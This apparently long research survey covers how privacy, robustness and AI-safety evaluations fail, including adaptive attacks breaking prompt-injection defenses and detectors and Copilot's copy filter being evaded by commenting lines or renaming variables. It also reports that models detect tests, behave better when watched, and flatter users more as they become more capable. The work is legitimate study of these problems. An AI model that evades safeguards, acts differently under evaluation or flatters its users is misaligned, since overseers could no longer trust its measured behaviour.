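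Many designers also went back to testing against fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve defenses with attackers that could adapt, including automated programs and more than 500 people in an online contest. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the automated attackers' success rates. The tests differed between defenses, so small differences in the rates mean little.

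| Kind of defense | Defenses tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra or repeated instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
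| A hidden check that the attacker is not expected to know about | Data Sentinel | defeated in every trial |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not expected to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MetaSecAlign had let through 2 percent of attacks from a fixed list, but it let through 96 percent of adaptive attacks. As with thermometer encoding, the low original figure reflected a weak test. Image researchers had fast, reliable attack programs to test with, but people are still better than programs at attacking language models. When Nasr and colleagues compared the two directly on a subset of the tasks, the human contestants together succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

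Results from 2026 are similar. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026) notes that many defenses have failed against adaptive attackers. Its own adaptive attacker found 664 attacks that succeeded against a defended model.

One simple defense has done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested nine defenses meant to stop a model from revealing secrets the testers had given it, using an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it. Code can search a reply for a few known secrets, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for harmful advice. The attacks also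 all came from one automated system, and the contest run by Nasr and colleagues showed that people can succeed where such systems fail.

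## Tests for private and non-copying machine learning, 2020 to 2026

By 2020, researchers had been publishing attacks on k-anonymity for about fifteen years, yet developers of machine learning systems then adopted tests with some of the same faults. A trained model can reveal the images, text or records it learned from. Differential privacy limits this, but it made models much less accurate, so developers looked for protection that reduced accuracy less and for simple ways to check that the protection worked.

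### Mixing images together

Hospitals that pool their patients' scans to train a shared model may break privacy laws. In *InstaHide*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed that each hospital disguise its images and train on the disguised versions. Models trained this way classified about 91 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95 percent after ordinary training and 72 percent with differential privacy.

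To encode a private image x₁, InstaHide mixes it with another private image, x₂, and with k − 2 images from a large public collection. It then flips the signs of the color values at random, having first rescaled them to average zero. For k = 4,

encoding = σ × (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + λ₄p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the public images, the λs are random weights that add up to 1, and σ is a random +1 or −1 for each color value. InstaHide mixes the private images' labels with the same weights. It encodes every image afresh each time training passes through the data.

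Huang and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to search for the public images in the mixture. With ten million public images and k = 4, there are about 10¹⁴ combinations to try. They related this search to a problem that is hard for arbitrary lists of numbers, although they accepted that photographs are not arbitrary. As with the letter-swapping cipher, a large number of combinations gives little protection if an attacker can avoid the search.

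Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, objected that the InstaHide paper claimed privacy without defining it, so nobody could prove the claim false. The designers' public contest, the *InstaHide Challenge* (2020), did give attackers a clear task, which was to recover 100 private images from 5,000 released encodings with k = 6.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 private images. They first discarded the signs, which were random and carried no information. They then trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings contained the same private image. It was right 91 percent of the time, and 96 percent when it could compare an encoding with four others from the same image. This let them sort the encodings into one group of about 100 for each private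 image.

The released labels gave the attackers most of the mixing weights. This left thousands of equations in which the private images were the unknowns and the public images were random noise that largely canceled out. The attackers did not need to identify which public images InstaHide had used, so the 10¹⁴ combinations were irrelevant. A larger k would have helped them, because the noise from more public images cancels better. The attack took about four hours of computing after ten hours of preparation, and Carlini put the cost at under $20.

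A separate attack predicted the random signs because the contest's software used an insecure random number generator. The designers could fix this implementation fault.

In a revised paper, Huang and colleagues replied that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the dataset's size. They also said that hospitals would normally share model updates computed from the encodings, not the encodings themselves. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) notes that neither side had tested InstaHide in that setting.

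The second reply is weak because Huang and colleagues' original security argument assumed that the attacker had every encoding. They conjectured that even matching two encodings of the same image would be hard, and the attack disproved this. They had also justified InstaHide partly by citing evidence that eavesdroppers can recover private images from model updates. If eavesdroppers can do that, they may be able to recover the encodings too.

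Sanjeev Arora, the senior designer, also wrote that InstaHide "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption". Carlini replied that the paper had not said so before the attack. In December 2020, about a month after the attack was published, Nokia gave InstaHide second place in its Bell Labs Prize, worth $50,000, according to Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*. The designers told Carlini that they had informed the prize committee.

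Repairs failed, as they had for white-box cryptography. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that randomly altering the images before encoding them defeated the first attack, but they then built a second attack that recovered the images.

Some weakening of the privacy definition was unavoidable. Carlini and colleagues proved that if a model can learn more than one task from encoded data, an attacker can sometimes tell which of two datasets someone encoded, even if they differ in a single image. For n images, the attacker's advantage over guessing is at least about 1/(3n), or 1/300 for the contest. This rules out secrecy as strong as encryption's, but not differential privacy, which allows a small advantage.

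### Blocking exact copies

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, which may include personal details or copyrighted text. The simplest safeguard is to block exact copies. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, for example, has an option to withhold suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tried to get past this option. They first gave Copilot the opening lines of a well-known function from the video game Quake that quickly estimates 1 divided by a square root, and Copilot did not complete it. When they put a comment symbol in front of each line, Copilot wrote out the entire function with the symbols added. When they gave the variables French names, it reproduced the code with those names. Copilot also reproduced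 other widely copied text without any such trick, because its output had changes in capital letters or spaces, or small mistakes, that got it past the filter.

GitHub's filter is secret and might have been badly built, so Ippolito and colleagues wrote their own, called MemFree. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. MemFree checks whether the next token would complete a run of ten tokens that appears in the training data, and if so makes the model choose a different one. For their tests, they listed every ten-token run that occurred at least ten times in an 800-gigabyte collection of text. The filter never let a listed run through.

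MemFree made the output much less similar to the training text, but near-copies still passed the filter. A model could write "&" for "and" and then continue the original passage until the filter next intervened. A passage could pass with only about one token in ten changed, and a reader would still recognize it as a copy.

Ippolito and colleagues also looked for near-copies in the output of unfiltered models, using a standard score for overlap between texts. In the worst case, they found twice as much memorized text as a search for exact copies had. They warn that the score can miss near-copies and flag text that a person would not call copied.

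The MemFree paper still defends exact matching as a way to find undeniable copying with little computation, and it reports that MemFree did not make the models worse at other tasks. GitHub accurately describes its option as blocking matches. But exact matching is an inadequate test of whether a model leaks its training data, since Copilot applied it and still reproduced the Quake function. That leak harmed nobody's privacy because the code was already public, although a model could leak a private document in the same way.

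A broader definition is hard to write. Nobody can list every style in which a model might restate a passage, and a definition that covers all paraphrases could also forbid a model from stating common facts.

### Keeping a distance from real records

Synthetic data are records that a program generates to resemble real ones. Hospitals and banks use them to share statistics without sharing anyone's actual record. As with k-anonymity, the concern is that someone will use the released data to learn about a real person.

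A popular test measures the distance to closest record, which is how far each synthetic record is from the most similar training record. The tester takes the same measurement for real records not used in training. The synthetic data pass if they are no closer to the training data than these real records are, usually judged at the 5th percentile of the distances. *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) justifies a similar measure on the grounds that a program that has learned its training data too closely will produce records unusually close to them.

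*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) compares this test with membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the data has HIV. The paper scores each attack by its chance of telling a dataset generated with the person's record from one generated without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

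The researchers used three older types of generator on three real datasets, making nine combinations. In seven of these, every synthetic dataset passed the distance test and two related tests. The attacks still scored above 0.6 for many of the unusual records they targeted, and above 0.8 for some. In one combination, the researchers attacked all 1,000 training records. The score was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54, although every synthetic dataset had passed the tests.

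Two newer generators based on diffusion models did no better. All 20 of their datasets passed the distance test, but for one of the generators, an attacker with access to the model could identify more than 20 percent of the training records in every dataset with no false alarms. Average distance did not reliably indicate the risk either. In the strongest correlation Yao and colleagues found, 0.47, more distant datasets tended to leak more rather than less, though ten datasets are too few to rule out chance.

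The clearest leak involved one person in a US census sample, the only one whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That country appeared in 92 percent of the synthetic datasets when the training data included this person and in none when it didn't. Anyone who saw the country in a release could therefore tell that the person had been in the training data. The distance test missed this because country is only one of 15 columns, and the synthetic records with that value differed from the person's real record in other columns.

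The test itself can also leak information. Georgi Ganev, who also worked on the 2025 study, and Emiliano De Cristofaro described how in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023). Suppose a service reports how many synthetic records exactly match a training record. An attacker asks for the number, adds Bob's record to the synthetic data and asks again. If the number rises, Bob was in the training data. An attacker who knows everything about Bob except his diagnosis can try each possible diagnosis until the number rises. These attacks require repeated access to the service's privacy scores, so they do not work against someone who publishes only a single file.

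The attacks in the 2025 study were also demanding. For the older generators, Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 models per target on similar data, which few attackers would do. But a company that calls its data anonymous needs to know about the risk from capable attackers, and the distance test did not detect that risk. Yao and colleagues accept that the test can detect extreme failures, such as synthetic data made up mostly of copies.

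Researchers still use the distance test, but recent papers combine it with others. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (June 2026) uses it for screening and adds two membership attacks. *CoRTeC* (November 2026) reports both kinds of test for data that already have differential privacy. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (June 2026) says that an absence of exact matches "does not establish privacy", and that a failed membership attack is evidence only about the attacks and records tested. As with robustness scores, a stronger attack might succeed.

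### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

In 2023 Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed near access-freeness, a mathematical guarantee against copyright infringement. US law treats a work as copied if its maker had access to the original and the two are substantially similar. Near access-freeness requires a model to stay close to a "safe" model trained without access to the original.

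Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model produces output y from prompt x, and let safe_c be a model trained without the copyrighted work c. The model is k-near access-free if

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_c(y | x)

for every work c, prompt x and output y. Suppose the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing something similar to a certain poem. If k is 10, the real model's chance is at most about one in a billion.

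This definition resembles differential privacy, but it limits each answer separately. Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that someone who sends many prompts to a model that meets the definition can extract its entire training set. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, written as 0 or 1. Another model answers prompt number 1 with the first bit of its training data, prompt number 2 with the second, and so on. Each answer has probability 1, twice the safe model's 1/2, so the model meets the definition with k = 1. A user could copy a poem of 1,000 letters, stored at 8 bits per letter, with 8,000 prompts. Smaller values of k only slow this down, because the model can give the correct bit slightly more than half the time, and the user can repeat each prompt and take the majority answer.

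The guarantee fails under composition, as k-anonymity's did when two hospitals published tables about Alice.

Cohen also found a problem with the main method that Vyas, Kakade and Barak had proposed for building such models. The method trains one model on each half of the training data. For each possible output, it takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add to 1. A poem that appears in only one half should then be an unlikely output, because the other model was not trained on it.

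Suppose, however, that the training method stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. A user types in the description of a poem. The table shows the result if the model trained without the poem has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing it.

| Output | Model that saw the poem | Model that did not | Lower of the two | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the poem | 1 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1 |
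| anything else | 0 | almost 1 | 0 | 0 |

The combined model therefore always outputs the poem. This does not contradict the theorem that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proved about the method, because k in their theorem can vary with the prompt. Here k is about 40, and 2⁴⁰ times one in a trillion is more than 1, so the bound does not limit the probability that the model outputs the poem.

Both of Cohen's models are contrived, since no developer would build a lookup table of poems. They show a flaw in the definition, but not that it affects realistic models, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings. The best practical evidence comes from Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi, who attacked image generators in 2024. Cohen reports that a single prompt using a picture's original caption produced an infringing copy 0.4 percent of the time. Sending it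 repeatedly and keeping the closest result raised this to 13.6 percent, and specially written prompts raised it to 77.4 percent. But the attacked system differed from the published method in how it decided which outputs to reject, so the guarantee may not have applied to it, and it is too early to conclude that the definition fails to protect in practice.

Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann objected on legal grounds, pointing out that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from another source. Cohen agrees and concludes that near access-freeness can help only by making similar outputs less likely.

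Cohen's replacement, clean-room copyright protection, covers everything a user does with the model, however many prompts that takes. It is named after the practice of having engineers who have never seen a rival's product build their own version from a description. A user is blameless if, for each copyrighted work, their chance of producing something similar would be at most a small number β with a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. Training meets the definition if every blameless user's chance of copying any work with the real model is at most κ. The definition excludes people who ask for a copy outright. Under mild assumptions, it rules out models that reproduce a work for anyone who describes its ideas.

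Cohen proved that differentially private training meets the definition if no copyrighted work contributes to more than one item in the training data. Leaving out a small extra term, the guarantee is

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β,

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the data draw on. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10 percent risk of copying needs a β of about 1 in 300 million. Cohen gives 1 in a million for this example, but the formula then puts the risk above 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. Cohen conjectures that a careful user could get β down to somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, so even the toast is close to the limit.

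Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. The data are also an obstacle, because a developer has to recognize parodies and adaptations as well as duplicates. Cohen thinks this is feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, which is enough to adapt an existing model to a new task. Cohen considers it "hopeless" for the data needed to train a large general-purpose model from scratch.

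## Warning signs that were visible before each failure

Some designers described the weakness of their own definition before anyone exploited it. Sweeney wrote in 2002 that k-anonymity mainly guards against known attacks. The same year, the white-box AES designers warned that a high ambiguity count means little if an attacker can find a shortcut. Other weaknesses became visible only after the attacks began. Eight warning signs recur in the failed cases, but some also appear in definitions that held up.

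### Signs in the definition

Some definitions set a condition on the published output and ignore the process that produced it. k-anonymity does this, and the minimality attack of 2007 exploited that omission. In 2006, Dwork had already placed the condition on the program that produces the output. *An Axiomatic View of Statistical Privacy and Utility* (Kifer and Lin, 2012) treats every privacy definition as a set of programs that people trust to turn sensitive data into safe data.

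A contrived system can meet some safety definitions and still reveal everything. Cohen wrote in 2022 that this was a well-known problem with k-anonymity. Samarati's 2001 footnote about groups whose members all share a health problem already implied an example, since a table made up entirely of such groups reveals every patient's diagnosis.

k-anonymity also depends on the data holder's guess about what attackers know, an assumption Sweeney stated openly in 2002. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883, and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. In 2019 *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applied this principle to machine learning. It allows designers to keep something secret only if they can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by using the system. An encryption key can meet both conditions. But a hospital can't replace the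 date of a patient's visit once a newspaper has printed it.

Another warning sign is that the guarantee fails under post-processing or composition, which means combining several releases. In 2002 Sweeney described attacks that combine releases, and in 2008 Ganta's team demonstrated one on independent releases. Cohen says a worthwhile privacy definition should not depend on assumptions about the data, should survive post-processing, and should weaken gradually under composition. Cohen argues that k-anonymity lacks all three properties in practice, and believes the edX file was the first real release shown to fail under composition.

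Finally, designers may fit a definition to the attacks they already know. *Reasoning about privacy using axioms* (Lin and Kifer, 2012) calls the usual way of judging privacy definitions "hit-or-miss", because researchers test whether one attack reveals one kind of information. Even if it doesn't, another attack might.

### Signs in the testing and the response

A defense is suspect if only its designers have tested it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that running existing attacks with their usual settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defenses. It advises designers to try as hard as they can to break a defense once they have finished it. A year later Tramèr and colleagues found that even designers who tried this usually stopped too soon.

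Another sign is a series of similar patches. By 2010, Cormode's team could count dozens of successors to k-anonymity. In robustness research, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a "persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks break them.

The last sign is that a method's supporters stop arguing that it protects people and argue only that it complies with the rules. Cohen observed this among defenders of k-anonymity, who claim that it meets regulatory standards but don't claim that it meets the stricter standards of security researchers. Complying with the law is a legitimate aim, but it doesn't show that the method keeps strangers from reading a patient's diagnosis.

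### What the privacy axioms catch

Kifer and Lin turned some of these concerns into formal rules, beginning with *Towards an axiomatization of statistical privacy and utility* (2010). Under their first axiom, on post-processing, a program that satisfies a privacy definition should still satisfy it after someone adds a computation that doesn't consult the original data. Under their second, on random choice, if two programs are acceptable, flipping a coin to decide which one to run should be acceptable too. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* calls these axioms consistency checks and says that a definition that fails them is flawed.

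k-anonymity fails the first axiom, although Kifer and Lin's example of this is harmless. Suppose someone takes a k-anonymous table and replaces every quasi-identifier value with a random number. The rows no longer match, so the table is not k-anonymous, but it reveals no more than before. Cohen's downcoding is a harmful example, because it is also a computation on the published table and it recovers details that the program had hidden. The axiom therefore flagged k-anonymity twelve years before Cohen's attack, but it couldn't show how serious the problem was.

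Some variants of differential privacy fail the same axiom. One of them lets a program exceed the usual limit on how much one record can change an output's probability, as long as this rarely happens. In Kifer and Lin's example, that limit is a factor of 2.

| Output | Probability with the first dataset | Probability with the second dataset | Within a factor of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0.79 | yes |
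| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | yes |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | no |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| B and D under one label | 0.10 | 0.21 | no |

At first the program exceeds the limit only 1 percent of the time. If someone gives B and D the same label, it exceeds the limit 21 percent of the time on the second dataset, although merging two labels can't reveal anything new. The definition is inconsistent, but it still gives some protection. Kifer and Lin point out that every program that meets it also meets a consistent version of differential privacy.

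Encryption also fails the first axiom, because decryption is a computation on the ciphertext that returns the original data. The axiom sets no limit on computing power, but semantic security depends on one. Kifer and Lin accept that encryption fails and conclude that a privacy definition of their kind should not rely on it. However, using the axiom to test whether encryption protects messages would lead to the wrong conclusion that it does not.

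A worthless definition can also satisfy both axioms, such as one that accepts every program, even a program that publishes the data unchanged. Kifer and Lin say that their axioms do not define privacy by themselves.

*Differential Privacy from Axioms* (Blanc, Pires and Pitassi, 2025) uses four stronger requirements for a measure of privacy:

- Reordering the records or remapping their values must not make a program less private.
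- A private program must not reveal almost the whole dataset.
- When someone combines several programs, the total privacy loss must grow more slowly than the number of programs.
- With k times as much data, it must be possible to do the same job with about 1/k of the privacy loss.

Blanc and colleagues proved that if a measure meets all four requirements, every program that counts as private under it has a differentially private counterpart that solves the same statistical problems, though the counterpart may need much more data and far more computation. They also showed that if any one requirement is dropped, a measure can meet the other three without protecting privacy. Without the rule about reordering, for example, a program that publishes the first half of its records can count as perfectly private. The same program can also count as private if the total loss is allowed to grow in proportion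 to the number of programs.

This last result leads to another false alarm, because a stricter definition can fail a requirement that a looser one meets. Dwork's original definition fails the third requirement because its limits add up from one release to the next. The version that passes is looser, since it adds a small allowance, δ, to the limit on each probability.

### Checking whether an attack is strong enough

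When designers report that their own attack failed, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test the attack. The test keeps most of the defended model but retrains its last layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the allowed limit, then runs the designers' attack on the altered model. If the attack misses these examples, its failure on the original model doesn't show that the model is robust.

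Zimmermann and colleagues applied this check to thirteen published defenses and required the attack to succeed on at least 95 percent of images. The original attacks failed the check for eleven defenses, two of which nobody had previously broken. For one of the two, the designers' attack found the planted example only 4 percent of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues then found an error in the evaluation code. With the error fixed and a longer attack, the model's accuracy fell from the reported 60 percent to 1 percent or less. For the other defense, a new attack reduced accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

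The check missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the designers had given a sound attack the wrong labels, so the attack sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing usually succeeded. All thirteen defenses were breakable, so the experiment can't measure how often the check would wrongly flag a sound evaluation.

### The signs in seven cases

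The table compares four failures with three definitions that held up. "Start" means the evidence was public when designers proposed the definition or defense, even if nobody had drawn the conclusion. A year means the sign appeared later. The robustness column refers to the 2018 defenses, and "iO" is indistinguishability obfuscation.

| Sign | k-anonymity | Heuristic obfuscation | Robustness scores | InstaHide | Semantic security | Differential privacy | iO |
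|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the output, not the process | start | start | no | no | no | no | no |
| A contrived system passes and reveals everything | start | start | start | no definition to test | no | if ε is large | start |
| Guess about what attackers know | start | only in secret designs | no | no | no | no | no |
| Fails under composition or post-processing | start | start | does not apply | 2020 | no | no | no |
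| Fitted to known or expected attacks | start | start | start | start | no | no | no |
| Only its designers have tested it | start | start | start | start | no | if ε is large | first candidate |
| Similar patches after each break | 2007 | 2009 | start | 2021 | no | no | 2016, candidates only |
| Supporters defend compliance | 2014 | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Fitting the definition to known or expected attacks was the only warning sign present from the start in all four failures and absent from all three successes. Sweeney designed k-anonymity around linkage attacks. The designers of white-box AES and InstaHide counted the combinations an attacker would have to search, but attackers found ways to avoid the search. A robustness score is the result of running particular attacks. The three successful definitions instead cover every attacker within any limits they state. Semantic security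 and iO limit the attacker's computing time, and differential privacy sets no limit.

Even this sign has an exception in Madry's adversarial training, which was fitted to one known attack but has held up since 2018 against the small input changes it was designed for. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still describes it as one of the few defenses that withstand adaptive attacks, although it works poorly on large models and doesn't protect against other kinds of change.

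A condition on the output is a reliable warning sign in these cases, since none of the successful methods has one, but robustness scores and InstaHide failed without one. A guess about what attackers know is a sign in fewer cases. It explains much of k-anonymity's failure, but the designers of the other failed methods usually assumed the attacker had full access and still underestimated what the attacker would do with it.

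Testing whether a definition holds under composition is a better guide. This test exposes three of the four failures, and it would probably have exposed InstaHide's earlier if anyone had tried to match several encodings of the same image before the contest.

The last two signs usually appear too late to prevent the first failures, but they can still help someone deciding whether to adopt an established method. Harvard and MIT, for example, chose k-anonymity for the edX data years after researchers had broken the original rule and several of its repairs.

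Counting the signs is a poor way to predict failure. k-anonymity shows all eight, but InstaHide shows four and iO shows three, two of them only in its early constructions. A developer who rejected anything with three or more signs would have rejected iO.

### Why iO looked empty

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) had one of the most alarming warning signs on the list. In 2001, Barak's team described a slow obfuscator that met the definition but could still expose a program's secrets. A skeptic at the time had no good way to distinguish iO from a complexity score, which designers can also raise without hiding anything.

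To tell the cases apart, it would have helped to ask whether an ordinary system that meets the definition leaks in the same way as the contrived one, and whether anyone can prove that the definition protects something people care about. Neither question had a clear answer for iO in 2001, and only the proofs of 2007 and 2013 showed what iO could protect.

By 2007, the minimality attack had shown that k-anonymity could fail with ordinary anonymization programs. Whether indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) protects a secret depends on the program being obfuscated. It does not guarantee that a key in an ordinary film player stays hidden, but the definition is still useful for other programs.

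Repeated patches are a warning about a definition only if the broken systems had met it. The broken candidates for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) had never satisfied iO, so their failures were a false alarm about the definition. The tables from Alice's two hospitals, however, did satisfy k-anonymity when they revealed her diagnosis.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows which definitions failed, and several entries could have been different. For example, a critic could once have said that semantic security was fitted to one expected attack, because it covers only passive eavesdroppers. The entry is "no" partly because the definition covers everything a passive attacker might compute, and partly because we now know that the gap could be closed.

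Designers' admissions are also easier to interpret in hindsight, and Sweeney's remark about known attacks now looks like a confession. An admission is a warning only if the limitation covers the harm that the definition was supposed to prevent. Careful designers of sound definitions list limitations too. Dwork wrote that groups get less protection than individuals, and Goldwasser and Rothblum wrote that iO gives no absolute guarantee about what stays hidden.

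The seven cases are also well known because they clearly failed or succeeded, so they aren't a random sample. They leave out weak definitions that nobody attacked and sound ones that attracted little interest. The table can show that a sign is unreliable, as the iO case does for contrived examples, but readers can't use it to estimate how likely a new definition with a given sign is to fail.

Research on robustness offers somewhat better samples. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses that leading conferences had accepted and that illustrated different ideas, and they reported every result. But all thirteen failed, so there were no sound defenses to compare them with. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses, nearly all of those at one conference that claimed, without proof, to resist an attacker with full access, and two held up.

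Their designers had tested those two defenses well. Madry's team had run all the checks for masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The other team had used a strong attack and reported only about 16 percent accuracy, at a limit where Madry's method kept over 70 percent. Nine defenses from one year are a small sample, but they suggest that thorough testing by the designers is a good sign even before outsiders try to break a defense.

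A warning sign adds little information when most defenses fail. Predicting that every defense would fail would have been right for seven of these nine defenses and all thirteen in the later study. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting from the assumption that a defense will fail and making its designers provide evidence that it won't.

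## AI safety benchmarks and safetywashing, 2022 to 2026

AI developers support many of their safety claims with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Like a robustness score, a benchmark score can rise without the danger falling. Safetywashing means presenting something, such as a higher score, as progress in safety when it isn't. Some safety benchmarks make this easy because they mostly measure how capable a model is. Newer models also often detect that they are being tested, and may behave better during tests than they otherwise would.

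### A word borrowed from greenwashing

Companies greenwash when they make themselves look less harmful to the environment than they are. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, warned that AI projects would do something similar as alignment research attracted money and attention. Scholl's example was a company that trained models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". One reader of the post remembered hearing the word "safetywashing" among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

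In this sense, "safetywashing" is an accusation about public relations, and it is hard to settle. A commenter on a follow-up post, *beware safety washing*, pointed out that people can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows what the correct approach to AI safety is. A lab that makes its chatbot less hateful might be relabeling ordinary product work, but the commenter thought such work was relevant to safety.

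Two years later, a paper also called *Safetywashing* gave the word a meaning that researchers could test. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organization, used it for capability improvements misrepresented as safety advances. Such misrepresentation is easy when a developer can raise a benchmark score just by training a bigger model.

### Correlating safety with capability

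Ren and colleagues began with 26 chat models and twelve general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. They then gave each benchmark a weight w and added up each model's weighted scores:

capability score of model i = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂.

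Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible. These totals accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the table, so a single number describes a model's general ability fairly well. Among the listed models, scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for a large one.

Next, Ren and colleagues scored the models on each safety benchmark, so that a higher score always meant safer, and compared the resulting ranking with the capability ranking. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The general benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at about that level is no more distinct from the general benchmarks than they are from each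 other. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 0.4 low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating ages, genders and races alike in decisions | 0.33 |
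| GCG jailbreaks | refusing harmful requests that carry a computer-generated suffix | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text-based adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. WMDP's negative correlation follows from its design, since a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. The sycophancy result is more worrying because the more capable models flattered their users more.

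ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests what a model knows about right and wrong, while MACHIAVELLI records how it behaves in a game. Capable models did well on ETHICS and worse on MACHIAVELLI. Ren and colleagues only guess that this distinction explains the different results, and they insist that researchers measure each benchmark's correlation with general capabilities instead of relying on such arguments.

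A metric can also mix safety and capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it assigns its answer a 70 percent probability. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the assigned probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. A model that always assigns 50 percent and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always assigns 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09. The scores differ because the Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

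Warnings from a benchmark's designers don't prevent misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes easier questions whose answers are stated in the text, for comparison with its ambiguous ones. Scores on the easier questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Ren and colleagues report that developers, including Google DeepMind, still presented these scores as evidence of safety. This overstated what the scores showed, because the designers had not offered those questions as a measure of bias.

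### What a high correlation does and doesn't show

A safety improvement still helps users when it comes from greater capability, for example if bigger models repeat fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues accept this, but in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), four of them argue that safety researchers should leave such problems to people who work on capability and concentrate on those that bigger models won't solve. They add that total risk may still rise, because the same models know more about weapons.

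They also hope that researchers will find training methods that make safety rise along with capability. If someone succeeded, the correlation would be high because the training had improved both. But a high correlation alone wouldn't show whether this had happened or the benchmark measured only capability.

Commenters on the post raised two other problems. First, nostalgebraist pointed out that a correlation ignores how much the scores vary. Suppose 26 models score between 70 and 71 percent on a safety test, in exact order of capability. The correlation is 1, but no company could advertise a one-point gain as a breakthrough, and a safety technique that raised the score to 90 percent would stand out clearly. Speaking only for himself, adamk agreed that variation matters and said the paper probably could have explained this.

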